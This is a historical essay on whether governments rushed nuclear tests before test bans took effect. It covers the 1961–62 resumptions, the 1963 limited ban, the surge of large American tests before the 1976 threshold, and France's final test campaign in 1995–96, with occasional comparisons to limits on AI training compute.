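Fishbowl, part of Dominic, launched warheads on rockets from Johnston Island to study explosions at very high altitude, including the electromagnetic pulse they produce. The first success, Starfish Prime, came on 8 July 1962. Another shot, Bluegill, failed during launch on 25 July and again on 15 October, and the crew had to destroy the rocket both times, according to the editors' notes to McCone (1962), *Memorandum for the Record*. Bluegill succeeded on 26 October, during the Cuban missile crisis. The last shot of the series, on 4 November,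 was also the last American test in the atmosphere.

The second Soviet series began in August, while Dominic was under way. It contained more tests than the first and its total yield was about 50% larger, although no single explosion was on the scale of the largest one in October 1961. The last atmospheric test at Novaya Zemlya took place on 25 December 1962.

### Fallout

Much of the radioactive material from these tests rose into the stratosphere and came down over the following years. UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee on radiation, estimates that the average person's annual dose from all atmospheric testing peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly 5 percent of the dose from natural sources. The peak came in 1963 because of the explosions of the previous two years. By 2000, the annual dose had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts.

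A small dose spread over the whole world can still do substantial harm in total. In 1958 Sakharov calculated that each megaton, even from a "clean" weapon, would cause about 6,600 early deaths over 8,000 years, because the explosion produces radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. At that rate, the 219 megatons at Novaya Zemlya would eventually cause about 1.4 million deaths. This estimate is very uncertain, since it assumes that tiny doses do proportionate harm, which scientists still debate, and includes people who will live thousands of years from now.

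Burr and Montford report that the U.S. National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States within the lifetimes of those exposed.

Fallout was one argument against resuming tests, but it was not decisive. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Kennedy that the risk from fallout was minimal compared with the risk that others would misjudge American nuclear strength (Rusk, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*). A note-taker at the April 1962 meeting that approved the Dominic tests recorded that everyone except the president seemed to think radiation in milk was no real problem.

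### Evidence for a rebound

If the 1961 tests were a rebound from the broken halt, the decision to resume should have come from the halt's failure or from an outside crisis, and the laboratories should have had a backlog of tests. The prediction about the decision is well supported. Khrushchev gave Chen Yi two motives, Berlin and better bombs, and neither depends on a coming ban. He was speaking in secret to an ally, so he had little reason to invent a respectable excuse, though he may have wanted to impress the Chinese with his toughness.

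Two months later he gave a longer list of reasons to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He said that France had gone on testing, that Western inspection was really espionage, and that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than its opponents and was entitled to catch up, an argument his government had already used in 1958. This version deserves less trust, because Khrushchev also told Nehru that the biggest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, when his designers had been working on a much larger one since July. Still, he told both men that a test ban without general disarmament was worthless, and he does not sound like he was hurrying to finish testing before a ban.

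There is also some evidence of a backlog. The 50-megaton bomb drew on a casing and a design principle that predated the moratorium, but the bomb itself was new, and so were some of the American devices. One of Dominic's most important designs was Ripple, a Livermore concept for getting a very high fusion yield from a light weapon. Weapon designers had kept developing ideas during the three years they could not test, so the backlog included ideas as well as hardware.

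The American totals also fit a rebound. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, none in the next two years, ten in 1961 and 98 in 1962. That averages 37 a year, not far above the 32 of 1957. Over the five years, then, the moratorium seems to have moved American tests around more than it reduced them. (The calculation says nothing about what the laboratories would have done without the halt. They might have tested more every year as their programmes grew.)

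Each side was also reacting to the other. In the winter of 1961–62 most of Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to follow the Soviet lead and test in the atmosphere. According to Time's *The Grimmest Meeting*, they wanted this because American scientists had concluded from the Soviet tests that the Soviets were now getting far more explosive power per pound of weapon and making progress on missile defence. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought atmospheric tests would be useful but that the country would be safe without them. When Kennedy announced his decision to test in March, he cited the recent Soviet tests and the needs of American security.

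### Evidence for a race

Sakharov's memoirs come closest to showing a race on the Soviet side in 1961. He had opposed resuming tests, and Khrushchev had publicly rebuked him for it at the July meeting. Once the decision was final, Sakharov wanted the big bomb to be "an absolute record", so that the series would get everything it could out of atmospheric testing and might be the last. He was not expecting a ban, though a designer who was would have reasoned the same way. He hoped that testing on this scale would make further tests unnecessary, and he was recalling his motives many years later.

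The speed of the project can also be explained without a ban. Khrushchev had a party congress in October and hoped to sign his German treaty by the end of the year. He had told Chen Yi that he wanted striking events for both occasions, and he announced the 50-megaton test in his opening speech to the congress.

Norris and Cochran attribute the record US total of 1962 to an expected halt in testing, but they cite no document for this, and the kinds of test carried out that year do not fit their explanation well. Roughly 60 of the 98 tests were underground, and the proposed limited ban would have allowed those. A broader ban was still officially under discussion, which might have given the laboratories a reason to hurry their underground tests too, but Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections such a ban required.

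The papers from late 1961 show some anxiety about another halt. In October Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, wrote to Rusk opposing any return to an uncontrolled moratorium, and the Pentagon asked Kennedy to approve a comprehensive test programme. In November Arthur Dean, the American negotiator in Geneva, said there was "naturally no chance whatsoever" of a promise not to test before a treaty was signed (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). Officials who had just been caught unprepared did not want to give up testing again on trust. That may have made them keener to test while they could, but this is different from racing a known deadline.

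At the April meeting, Kennedy did ask for Dominic to start as soon as possible after it was announced and to end quickly, but he did so because he wanted to limit bad publicity. Compressing a test series to limit protests produces the same crowded calendar as trying to beat a ban.

By late summer a deadline had appeared. On 27 August 1962 Kennedy and Macmillan offered a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water as an alternative to a full ban. Two days later Kennedy said 1 January 1963, a date under discussion in Geneva, was a reasonable target for ending tests. On 6 September the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission asked him to approve changes and additions to the Dominic test series, and he did, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Action, 504th NSC Meeting, September 6* (1962). In November the United Nations General Assembly asked for tests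 to stop by 1 January.

Nine Dominic tests followed between 2 October and 4 November. Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, point to more ordinary causes than a last-minute surge. The first test, of Ripple, failed, which may be why the commission added another. The high-altitude shots had fallen behind schedule after the launch failures, and officials held Bluegill until the astronaut Walter Schirra returned from orbit on 3 October. The January date may have contributed to some of the additions, but there is no sign that it produced anything like the autumn rush of 1958.

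The Soviet case is more suggestive of a race before a ban. On 28 September, in the middle of his own test series, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy welcoming what he took to be American agreement in principle to an atmospheric ban combined with an underground moratorium (quoted in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*). The Soviets kept testing until a week before the target date, as a government that thought the halt might be real would have done. But the series had begun in early August, before the Western offer, and Soviet leaders also had reason to respond to Dominic, the American test series. Sakharov's memoirs suggest another cause, rivalry between the two Soviet weapons laboratories. That September he tried and failed to stop them from testing two devices he thought were nearly the same.

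An approaching ban may have lengthened the Soviet series of 1962 or kept its designers from postponing tests until 1963, but it cannot explain why either country started testing again.

### Did anyone rush in the summer of 1963?

The year 1963 offers clearer evidence on whether countries race to test before a ban, because a ban on atmospheric testing was actually coming. Until late spring, Khrushchev had rejected any treaty that left out underground tests. On 10 June, in a speech at American University, Kennedy called for a new effort and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately ruled out inspections, which ended the chance of a full ban, so the negotiators turned to a limited one. They initialled it on 25 July. Ministers signed it on 5 August, the U.S. Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19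 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

The ban took effect 77 days after the treaty was initialled. That was a week longer than the notice period in 1958, during which the United States fired 37 devices in Nevada. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere between the speech and the start of the ban. The last American atmospheric test was seven months before the speech, and the last Soviet one was more than five months before it. Britain had not tested in the atmosphere since 1958.

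The United States did keep testing underground. Norris and Cochran count 29 tests in the first half of 1963 and attribute these to the expected treaty too. But every American test since 9 November 1962 had been underground, so none of the 29 was a kind of test the treaty was about to ban. The United States was also testing less often than in 1962.

A rush was less attractive than in 1958, partly because both countries had just finished very large atmospheric series and had results to study. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, although that cost more. Hurrying was politically riskier too, because Kennedy had made a public promise and a new atmospheric test over the Pacific or the Arctic could have wrecked the treaty before the Senate voted. In terms of the inequality in the first section, the value of one more atmospheric test had fallen and the risk of hurrying had risen, so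 even a near-certain ban was not enough to set off a surge.

Readiness mattered too, at least for the largest weapons. In March 1963 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs formally asked for a very powerful bomb that would fit a B-52, but they wanted it without further nuclear tests. The commission had said the previous December that it could have such devices ready to test only by the end of 1963, and only by diverting much of the laboratories' effort. The treaty therefore came too soon for a race to test this weapon before the ban.

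The US Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a strong programme of permitted tests and improved its monitoring of other countries. One resulting commitment, Safeguard C, required the country to stay ready to resume testing in the forbidden environments, which it had not done after 1958. Engineers at Sandia, which built the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, worked on huge bomb casings so that aircraft could drop experimental devices if atmospheric testing resumed. The treaty also allowed a country to withdraw.

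Most of the effort went into underground testing. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Pentagon and the commission began preparing underground tests with higher yields than before. The treaty did not limit their yields.

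## What happened when the limit was on the size of tests?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in July 1974, capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Of all the limits on testing, it is the closest in form to a compute cap, because it set a maximum size from a fixed date and left smaller tests legal. The United States responded with a surge of large tests, though its total number of tests hardly changed. It carried out twelve tests above 200 kilotons in the eleven months before the deadline, compared with only one in the previous three and a half years.

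### Why 150 kilotons

In March 1974 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, agreed with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to seek a ban on explosions above a certain size, without specifying the size. Nixon was due in Moscow that summer and wanted an agreement to sign there. Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the delegation arrived for "a few days" of technical discussions and stayed for five weeks.

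The weapons programme pushed the limit up. Ernest Graves, an Army general then working in the programme, remembered in an oral history that the first proposal was for 50 kilotons. He asked the laboratories to study it, and they concluded that a 50-kiloton limit would seriously restrict their ability to improve designs. Halving a warhead's weight without reducing its yield, for example, allows a smaller and cheaper missile. Graves credited the programme's push with tripling the limit to 150 kilotons.

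The United States had less reason to test at much higher yields. Large explosions in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas. Cannikin, a 1971 test of a missile defence warhead in Alaska with an official yield of "less than 5 megatons", had caused a public uproar, and the government no longer saw a need for tests that big.

A lower limit would also have been harder to police, because seismometers abroad can confuse a small explosion with an earthquake. At 150 kilotons, each country could tell the difference without entering the other's territory, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's fact sheet *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976).

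Some officials thought a limit this high would achieve very little. In March 1974 two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, warned in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* that a threshold equivalent to about 140 kilotons in hard rock would be "an international laughing matter" without a firm commitment to lower it over time. The treaty set a slightly higher limit with no schedule for lowering it, only a promise to keep negotiating towards a full ban.

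The American delegation never agreed on a limit. Ifft reports that the State Department and the arms control agency wanted a lower limit and the Defense Department a higher one, within a range of roughly 100 to 200 kilotons. The negotiators left the choice to Nixon and Brezhnev, who settled on 150.

### Who wanted the delay

The American government wanted time to finish its large tests before the limit applied. In June 1974, *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974) set out Nixon's conditions for a treaty. The ban should start no earlier than 1 January 1976. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department had until 19 June to submit a programme to "complete all essential testing above a 100 KT threshold" by 1 January 1976.

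The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted more time before the limit began. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), they proposed a start no earlier than July 1976, asked for a quota of five tests a year above the threshold for a limited period, and ruled out any moratorium before the treaty took effect. They did not get the quota, but the final date, 31 March 1976, fell halfway between Nixon's earliest date and theirs.

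"We insisted that we wanted 18 months", Graves said, so that the laboratories could complete programmes that needed high-yield tests. They also won extra money for the work. Unlike in 1958, the government planned the surge first and then negotiated a start date that left room for it.

The delay may also have made the treaty easier for its opponents to accept. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported that the commission, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed a threshold ban, partly because they feared it would lead to a full one. When the Carter administration considered a full ban in 1977, the Joint Chiefs again asked for a start date late enough to let them finish testing key systems, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff chronology (1980).

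### Large American tests, quarter by quarter

The U.S. Department of Energy gives most yields only as ranges, and one of these, 20 to 200 kilotons, includes the treaty limit of 150. The tests listed above 200 kilotons therefore give a minimum count of those over the limit, while tests in the 20 to 200 range may or may not have exceeded it.

| Quarter | All tests | Above 200 kilotons | 20 to 200 kilotons |
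|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, January to March | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| April to June | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| July to September | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October to December | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974, January to March | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| April to June | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| July to September | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| October to December | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1975, January to March | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| April to June | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| July to September | 1 | 0 | 0 |
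| October to December | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1976, January to March | 10 | 7 | 2 |

(The totals include one joint test with Britain, in May 1974. The last column leaves out two tests in spring 1973 for which the list gives exact yields, both below 150 kilotons.)

No test above 200 kilotons took place in the ten months after the signing. That fits the roughly one year it took to prepare a shaft test, and it suggests that the laboratories had few very large tests ready. If they had had only ten weeks' notice, as in 1958, they could probably have carried out hardly any of the twelve tests.

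The surge did not raise the annual total, which fell from 24 tests in 1973 to 23 in 1974, 22 in 1975 and 21 in 1976. Large tests replaced small ones. In 1974, 18 of the 23 tests yielded less than 20 kilotons, but in the first quarter of 1976 only one of the ten did. After the deadline, eight of the remaining eleven tests that year were below 20 kilotons.

The true number of tests above 150 kilotons was probably higher than twelve. Norris and Cochran give unofficial yield estimates for individual tests. Outsiders usually work out such estimates from seismic signals. Of the tests after the signing whose yield range straddles 150 kilotons, they put at least six above that level, which would bring the total to 18 or more.

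### The Anvil series

The first three of the twelve large tests, called Tybo, Mast and Camembert, took place in May and June 1975. The other nine belonged to Operation Anvil, which began that September. All twelve took place in shafts in Nevada.

| Test | Date | Laboratory | Official yield (kilotons) | Unofficial estimate (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasseri | 28 October 1975 | Livermore | 200 to 1,000 | 1,200 |
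| Inlet | 20 November 1975 | Los Alamos | 200 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Muenster | 3 January 1976 | Livermore | 200 to 1,000 | 800 |
| Fontina | 12 February 1976 | Livermore | 200 to 1,000 | 900 |
| Cheshire | 14 February 1976 | Livermore | 200 to 500 | 350 |
| Estuary | 9 March 1976 | Los Alamos | 200 to 500 | 350 |
| Colby | 14 March 1976 | Livermore | 500 to 1,000 | 800 |
| Pool | 17 March 1976 | Los Alamos | 200 to 500 | 500 |
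| Strait | 17 March 1976 | Los Alamos | 200 to 500 | 200 |

The estimates are rough. The one for Kasseri is above the top of its official range, so at least one of them must be wrong. If the estimates are about right on average, the seven tests of early 1976 released a total of nearly 4 megatons.

Six of the nine tests took place in less than five weeks, from Fontina to Strait. Crews fired Pool and Strait half an hour apart, two weeks before the deadline. These tests were big engineering jobs. The device for Muenster, for example, lay about 4,760 feet underground. Graves recalled that the laboratories had difficulty completing the programme, though he judged it a success overall.

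### Which warheads needed the large tests

The official list describes all twelve as "weapons related", so none was a weapons effects test, but it does not match them to particular warheads.

Kissinger was worried about the warhead for Trident, the Navy's next submarine missile, and asked his advisers in March 1974 how a threshold would affect it. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote their memorandum partly to answer him, but the government has kept the relevant passages secret. They did say designers could make and test some improvements to large weapons at reduced yield, so a warhead above the limit might not need a full-yield test. The public record therefore shows that the government considered some large tests essential, but not which warheads they were for.

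Britain was also developing a warhead, Super Antelope. Britain tested in Nevada, so an American limit would in practice apply there. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected testing of the warhead to take about two more years, or less than one in a crash programme. But Britain did not rush. It held no tests between May 1974 and August 1976, five months after the deadline, and the August test was below the limit. Either the warhead did not need a larger test or Britain chose to do without one.

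Most of the American tests were probably brought forward, since both Nixon's order and Graves's account describe finishing work the laboratories already needed to do. The extra money could also have paid for some additional tests.

### The Soviet tests

The Soviet Union tested more large devices than the United States in these years. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976, using a Russian history of Soviet testing published in 1997. Three of them yielded between 1.5 and 10 megatons, more than any American test of the period. These yields come from Russian records rather than foreign seismic estimates.

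Ifft's total covers the whole five years, so we can't tell from it whether the tests clustered before the deadline as the American ones did. Official Soviet data list 18 tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973, or 3.6 a year. If all of Ifft's 24 came before the deadline, the rate from 1972 onwards was about 5.6 a year. This suggests a possible increase, but both periods include 1972 and 1973, and the later one begins more than two years before anyone agreed to a threshold.

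The Soviet Union may also have had less need to hurry. It was developing a new generation of intercontinental missiles, each carrying several warheads, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought it had probably already tested the warheads for them. This was one reason they called the proposed ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement".

### Keeping to a number

The deadline arrived before the treaty was in force. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, had not yet sent it to the Senate because the two countries were still negotiating a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals (White House, *Notice to the Press*, 1976). Without the companion treaty, a country could have disguised a large weapons test as a peaceful explosion. That treaty, signed in May 1976, applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted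 as a weapons test, so nobody had to prove what it was for. Ford submitted both treaties in July, but the Senate did not approve them until 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they would respect the limit, and the official American list includes no test above it after March 1976.

A ceiling on test size is harder to comply with than a full ban, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* quotes an understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union that one or two "slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would examine each Soviet breach to make sure it was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

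American planners intended to use the full allowance. The State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding* records a decision to test "at design yields up to 150 kilotons". If actual yields fall evenly on either side of the prediction, a device designed for exactly 150 kilotons will break the limit about half the time. Another document published by the State Department called the policy defective for this reason and recommended testing only devices whose highest credible yield was 150. (A limit on training compute would largely avoid this problem, since a developer can count operations as a run proceeds and stop it.)

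Norris and Cochran note that the United States later gave the Soviet Union the exact yields of four tests from 1979 to 1983, which were 138, 139, 140 and 143 kilotons. The laboratories were clearly testing close to the limit, and Ifft thinks it is unclear how often they accidentally exceeded it.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

American critics soon accused the Soviet Union of cheating, often through leaks to newspaper columnists. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could measure its yields directly, so seismologists estimated them from the strength of the tremor, and the conversion to kilotons depended on the rock. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test at the 150-kiloton limit might sometimes look like 300 kilotons.

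The uncertainty also made the accusations hard to refute. The Soviet site had hard rock, which absorbs less of an explosion's energy than the softer rock in Nevada, so the same yield produces a stronger tremor there. Analysts who correct too little for this will overestimate Soviet yields. British seismologists made a larger correction than their American colleagues and got lower estimates. According to Ifft, experts eventually accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. He adds that it is still unknown whether any Soviet test exceeded 150 kilotons.

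The treaty contained a partial remedy. Each country was to give the other the yields and locations of some past tests, along with details of the local geology, so that seismologists could calibrate their instruments. But they would exchange the data only on ratification, and the suspicion of cheating had become an argument against ratifying. So the two countries observed the limit for more than fourteen years without the treaty's checks.

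The United States and the Soviet Union broke the deadlock by measuring each other's explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists monitored a test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists monitored one in Kazakhstan. The Americans put a cable down a second hole near the device and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gives the yield without relying on distant seismometers. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on rules that allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections for those above 35. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Soviet and then Russian monitors measured two American tests before American testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never used their right to measure Soviet tests, because Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had halted them in 1991.

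## Why did France carry out six more tests in 1995 and 1996?

France carried out its last six nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996, after a halt of more than three years and while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a full ban. President Jacques Chirac said openly that he was testing because the ban was coming, and he promised to sign the treaty afterward. He argued that French scientists needed data from a few more explosions before they could replace testing with computer simulation. Critics doubted that simulation needed so many tests. France also lost a good deal of goodwill over the tests, which probably helps explain why it stopped at six when Chirac had announced eight.

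### The halt of 1992

On 8 April 1992, six months after the Soviet Union stopped testing, Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told the French parliament that President François Mitterrand was suspending that year's tests in the Pacific. Mitterrand wrote to President George Bush the same day that he might reverse the decision if other countries did not follow his example. The letter appears in *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, published by the French atomic energy commission (CEA) in April 2026. The United States and Britain also stopped testing, and Mitterrand kept the French suspension in place until he left office in May 1995.

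The suspension surprised the CEA, which designs France's warheads, even though it had started a programme called PALEN in 1991 to prepare for limits on testing. The CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), a brochure on the programme's history, describes the moratorium as unexpected. A French Senate report of June 1995 criticised Mitterrand for acting on the eve of a test campaign, when simulation was still too little developed. The American laboratories had ten weeks to hurry before the halt of 1958, but the CEA had no notice and was left with tests it had prepared and could not carry out.

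French politicians and experts spent the next three years arguing over whether the country had enough data to do without testing. In July 1993 the government appointed a group of experts, chaired by the chief of the defence staff, to judge how the suspension was affecting French weapons, according to its reply to the deputy Léonce Deprez (1993). In its reply to another deputy, François Rochebloine, the government already described something like the later campaign. It said any return to testing would be short and would aim to catch up with American and Russian simulation so that France could stop testing for good.

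According to a French Senate opinion from the autumn of 1993, experts disagreed about when simulation could replace tests, and the defence minister had told senators that more tests would make this possible sooner. France had carried out fewer than 200 tests, compared with about 950 American and 700 Soviet ones. The senator who wrote the opinion also worried that a halt would demotivate skilled weapons scientists and prevent France from developing less powerful, more precise warheads.

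Prime Minister Édouard Balladur said in October 1993 that France would accept no permanent ban as long as tests seemed essential to the technical credibility of its nuclear force. Mitterrand disagreed. In May 1994 he told political, industrial and military leaders that France must learn to develop the weapons it would need around 2010 without new tests, and that if this was difficult, it was their job to find a way. A year later Thierry de Montbrial, the director of a French foreign policy institute, told senators that it was still unclear whether simulation could reliably replace tests. He regretted that France had no independent experts who could check the case for more tests.

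### Eight tests, then a signature

In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that negotiators should finish the test ban by the end of 1996. Chirac took office the same month, and on 13 June he announced that France would carry out a last series of tests from September, finish by the end of May 1996, and sign the test ban that autumn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a panel of military experts had urged him to resume testing and wanted laboratory substitutes ready by 2002. He said all the experts he had consulted agreed.

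The first test came twelve weeks after the announcement. All six took place in shafts beneath two atolls in French Polynesia.

| Date (Greenwich time) | Atoll | Official yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 1995 | Moruroa | under 20 kilotons |
| 1 October 1995 | Fangataufa | under 110 kilotons |
| 27 October 1995 | Moruroa | under 60 kilotons |
| 21 November 1995 | Moruroa | under 40 kilotons |
| 27 December 1995 | Moruroa | under 30 kilotons |
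| 27 January 1996 | Fangataufa | about 120 kilotons |

A French Senate opinion that autumn set out the three purposes Chirac gave for the series. One was to qualify the TN-75, a warhead for the missiles on France's new Triomphant-class submarines, because the moratorium had prevented its final test. Another was to try out designs that would be easier to guarantee without testing. The third was to collect physical data for simulation, which was the official reason for the first test. Officials said the sixth test was to check the arsenal's safety and reliability, but The Independent's *France weighs need for a final N-test* (1996) cited reports that it was a further test of the TN-75.

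The official yields are rough. The second test's tremor was no stronger than the first's, although the official ceiling on its yield was more than five times higher. Roger Clark, a seismologist at Leeds University, told The Independent that France consistently overstated its yields and that the second test might have been below 20 kilotons. The newspaper speculated that the fusion stage of that test had not gone off properly. If so, the designers would have had reason to try again, which could explain the large test in January, but this is guesswork.

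Six tests in five months was a fast pace but not a high total by French standards. From 1975 to 1991 France carried out 141 underground tests, or about eight a year. The campaign looks like a surge mainly because France had not tested in the three years before it. It was also partly a rebound, since the TN-75 test and some of the physics experiments were left over from 1992.

### What simulation needs from a real explosion

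To simulate a hydrogen bomb, designers write equations for each stage of the explosion (chemical, fission and fusion) and link them together. They divide a model of the warhead into tens or hundreds of millions of small cells, and a computer calculates what happens in each cell from one moment to the next. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but require a faster computer.

The equations must describe matter at billions of times atmospheric pressure and at temperatures of up to a billion degrees. Laboratory experiments can check parts of the model. For example, X-ray machines show how the explosive behaves, and large lasers heat and compress a tiny target to study fusion. But only a nuclear explosion checks all the parts together, so CEA calls the results of its old tests irreplaceable, and its designers still compare their calculations with them.

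The final campaign helped in two ways. Some tests were physics experiments with many instruments, which showed how changing one feature of a device affected its performance. Others tried out a "robust" design, which still works if its materials age or a part differs slightly from the plan. Such a design gives up some performance for a wider margin for error, so an imperfect model can be good enough to guarantee that it will work. Jérôme Demoment, the head of the CEA's military division, said under oath in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2025) that the robust design had worked, and that this allowed Chirac to end testing for good.

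Test data can also become more useful with time. Between 1996 and 2010 the CEA increased the computing power of its simulation programme 20,000-fold, so it could analyse measurements from the 1990s in far more detail than it could at the time. The laboratory equipment took longer than planned. In 1995 the senators expected the main laser to fire its first shots in 2003, but it entered service only in 2014.

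### Why a last campaign can make a ban acceptable

A government will sign a ban only if the ban is worth more to it than the tests it gives up. Suppose the treaty is worth 6 points to France. By giving up testing, France loses 10 points if it cannot simulate its weapons and 3 points if it can. A last test campaign would let it simulate them, but France would lose 2 points in money and reputation. Signing straight away would leave France 4 points worse off, so it refuses. If it tests first and then signs, it gains 1 point.

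On these numbers, France would sign only if it could carry out a last test campaign first. Other countries might then reasonably prefer a few more explosions followed by a ban to a treaty without France. The senators argued along these lines and called the months before the treaty the last window for a campaign. A government that just wanted more tests could make the same argument, so it matters that Chirac had committed to a maximum number of tests and an end date.

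The case depends entirely on how much the tests improved simulation. In the example, if France could already simulate its weapons well enough to reduce the loss from giving up tests to 5 points, it would gain by signing at once. Outsiders could not check this, because the people who knew most about French warheads also wanted to test them.

### The case against the tests

Suzanna van Moyland, an arms control expert at the London organisation Vertic, thought eight tests were too many and too expensive if the aim was only to calibrate computers. She suspected that the military was also using the opportunity to test two new warheads, one for submarines and one for an air-launched missile (Wilkie, 1995, *Paris strives to stay in race*). Wilkie added that Britain and the United States were preparing to maintain their weapons with old test data and better computers, and that weapons laboratories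 had an interest in their own survival.

The French answered that the United States had carried out more than five times as many tests as France and so had far more data. Borrowing American methods would have been difficult because the two countries' warheads used different technologies, and it would have made an independent nuclear force depend on an ally. The senators also denied that France was designing new types of weapon, pointing out that robust designs were a move away from more sophisticated ones.

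Van Moyland was right about the submarine warhead, although the government had never hidden it. The denial about new weapons is true only in a narrow sense. CEA says that the simulation programme produced two later warheads, one for aircraft and one for submarines, and that the programme needed the final campaign. The tests therefore helped France to build new warheads after the ban as well as to maintain old ones. It is still impossible to judge from the public record whether France could have managed with two or three tests, or none. It stopped at six, which suggests only that it did not need all eight.

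### The political price

Greenpeace sent a ship towards Moruroa to protest against the first test, and French police arrested two of its activists there hours before the explosion, according to *France Resumes Nuclear Tests* (Maclean's, 1995). The day after the test, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the international airport terminal and looted shops in Papeete, the capital of French Polynesia. Japan, Australia and New Zealand condemned one test after another. After the last test, New Zealand said it would take decades to rebuild diplomatic ties.

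Some critics accused France of breaking its word. City of Hiroshima's *Protest letter against the France announcement of resumption of nuclear test* (1995) argued that the nuclear powers had agreed in May not to test until the treaty took effect. The senators replied that the agreed text asked only for "the utmost restraint" and that the conference had rejected a promise to extend the moratorium. On this reading, France had broken no agreement, but this argument did little to calm public opinion abroad.

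The economic damage was small. Sales of well-known French wines dipped in Japan and northern Europe, but France remained the world's most popular tourist destination in 1995, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits*. The diplomatic damage was greater, especially in Europe. Ten of the European Union's 15 members voted at the United Nations for a halt to testing. When Prime Minister Alain Juppé suggested that French nuclear weapons might help protect the rest of the Union, few governments were interested.

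French officials admitted that they had presented the campaign badly. The Foreign Ministry described it as a step towards a total ban, while the Defence Ministry stressed that it would keep France a major nuclear power. Both descriptions were accurate, but the Defence Ministry's made the Foreign Ministry's harder to believe.

### Why France stopped at six

Chirac announced the end of testing on television on 29 January 1996, two days after the sixth explosion. He said that France now had a reliable and modern defence. He acknowledged the public concern but did not say that it had changed his plans. The Irish Times' *Relived Chirac says French N tests are over* quotes him as saying, "I was not unmoved by this movement of public opinion".

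Some evidence supports the view that the tests had produced enough data. Eight tests was always the maximum. Chirac said on the day of the first test that he might stop early if the first explosions produced enough information, and the senators, writing that autumn, expected fewer than eight. The CEA may have planned one or two spares in case a test failed.

The timing of Chirac's decision to stop after six tests points more towards politics. Officials had said a seventh test would depend on data from the sixth, which would take some days to analyse. Chirac announced the end of the tests before then, shortly before a state visit to Washington. Dejevsky (1996), in *France calls a halt to nuclear test programme*, found him "noticeably chastened" and thought that opposition within France had stung him most. Strategic analysts told The Moscow Times that the political damage from the series had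 almost certainly outweighed the military gain.

The two explanations are compatible. A seventh test would have taught the designers less than the first few had, and each explosion brought more condemnation. Outside pressure probably helped cut the series short, but France still carried out the tests it considered most important.

### Zero yield and the end of the test site

The uproar may also have made the treaty stricter. In the summer of 1995, negotiators were still undecided on whether the ban should allow very small explosions. The United States had considered exempting some tests, including ones with yields of about two kilograms of TNT. On 10 August, two months after Chirac's announcement, France backed a ban on explosions of any size, and President Clinton did the same the next day. The senators noted that this "zero option" would soften foreign criticism of the French tests.

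Chirac later said he believed France had been the first to propose the idea, and CEA repeats the remark in its 2026 account. The senators, writing at the time, credited Australia with the proposal and said France had come to support it. The 2026 account also treats the final campaign as a short step towards the treaty and hardly mentions the protests. It is more useful for dates and documents than for judging whether the campaign was worthwhile.

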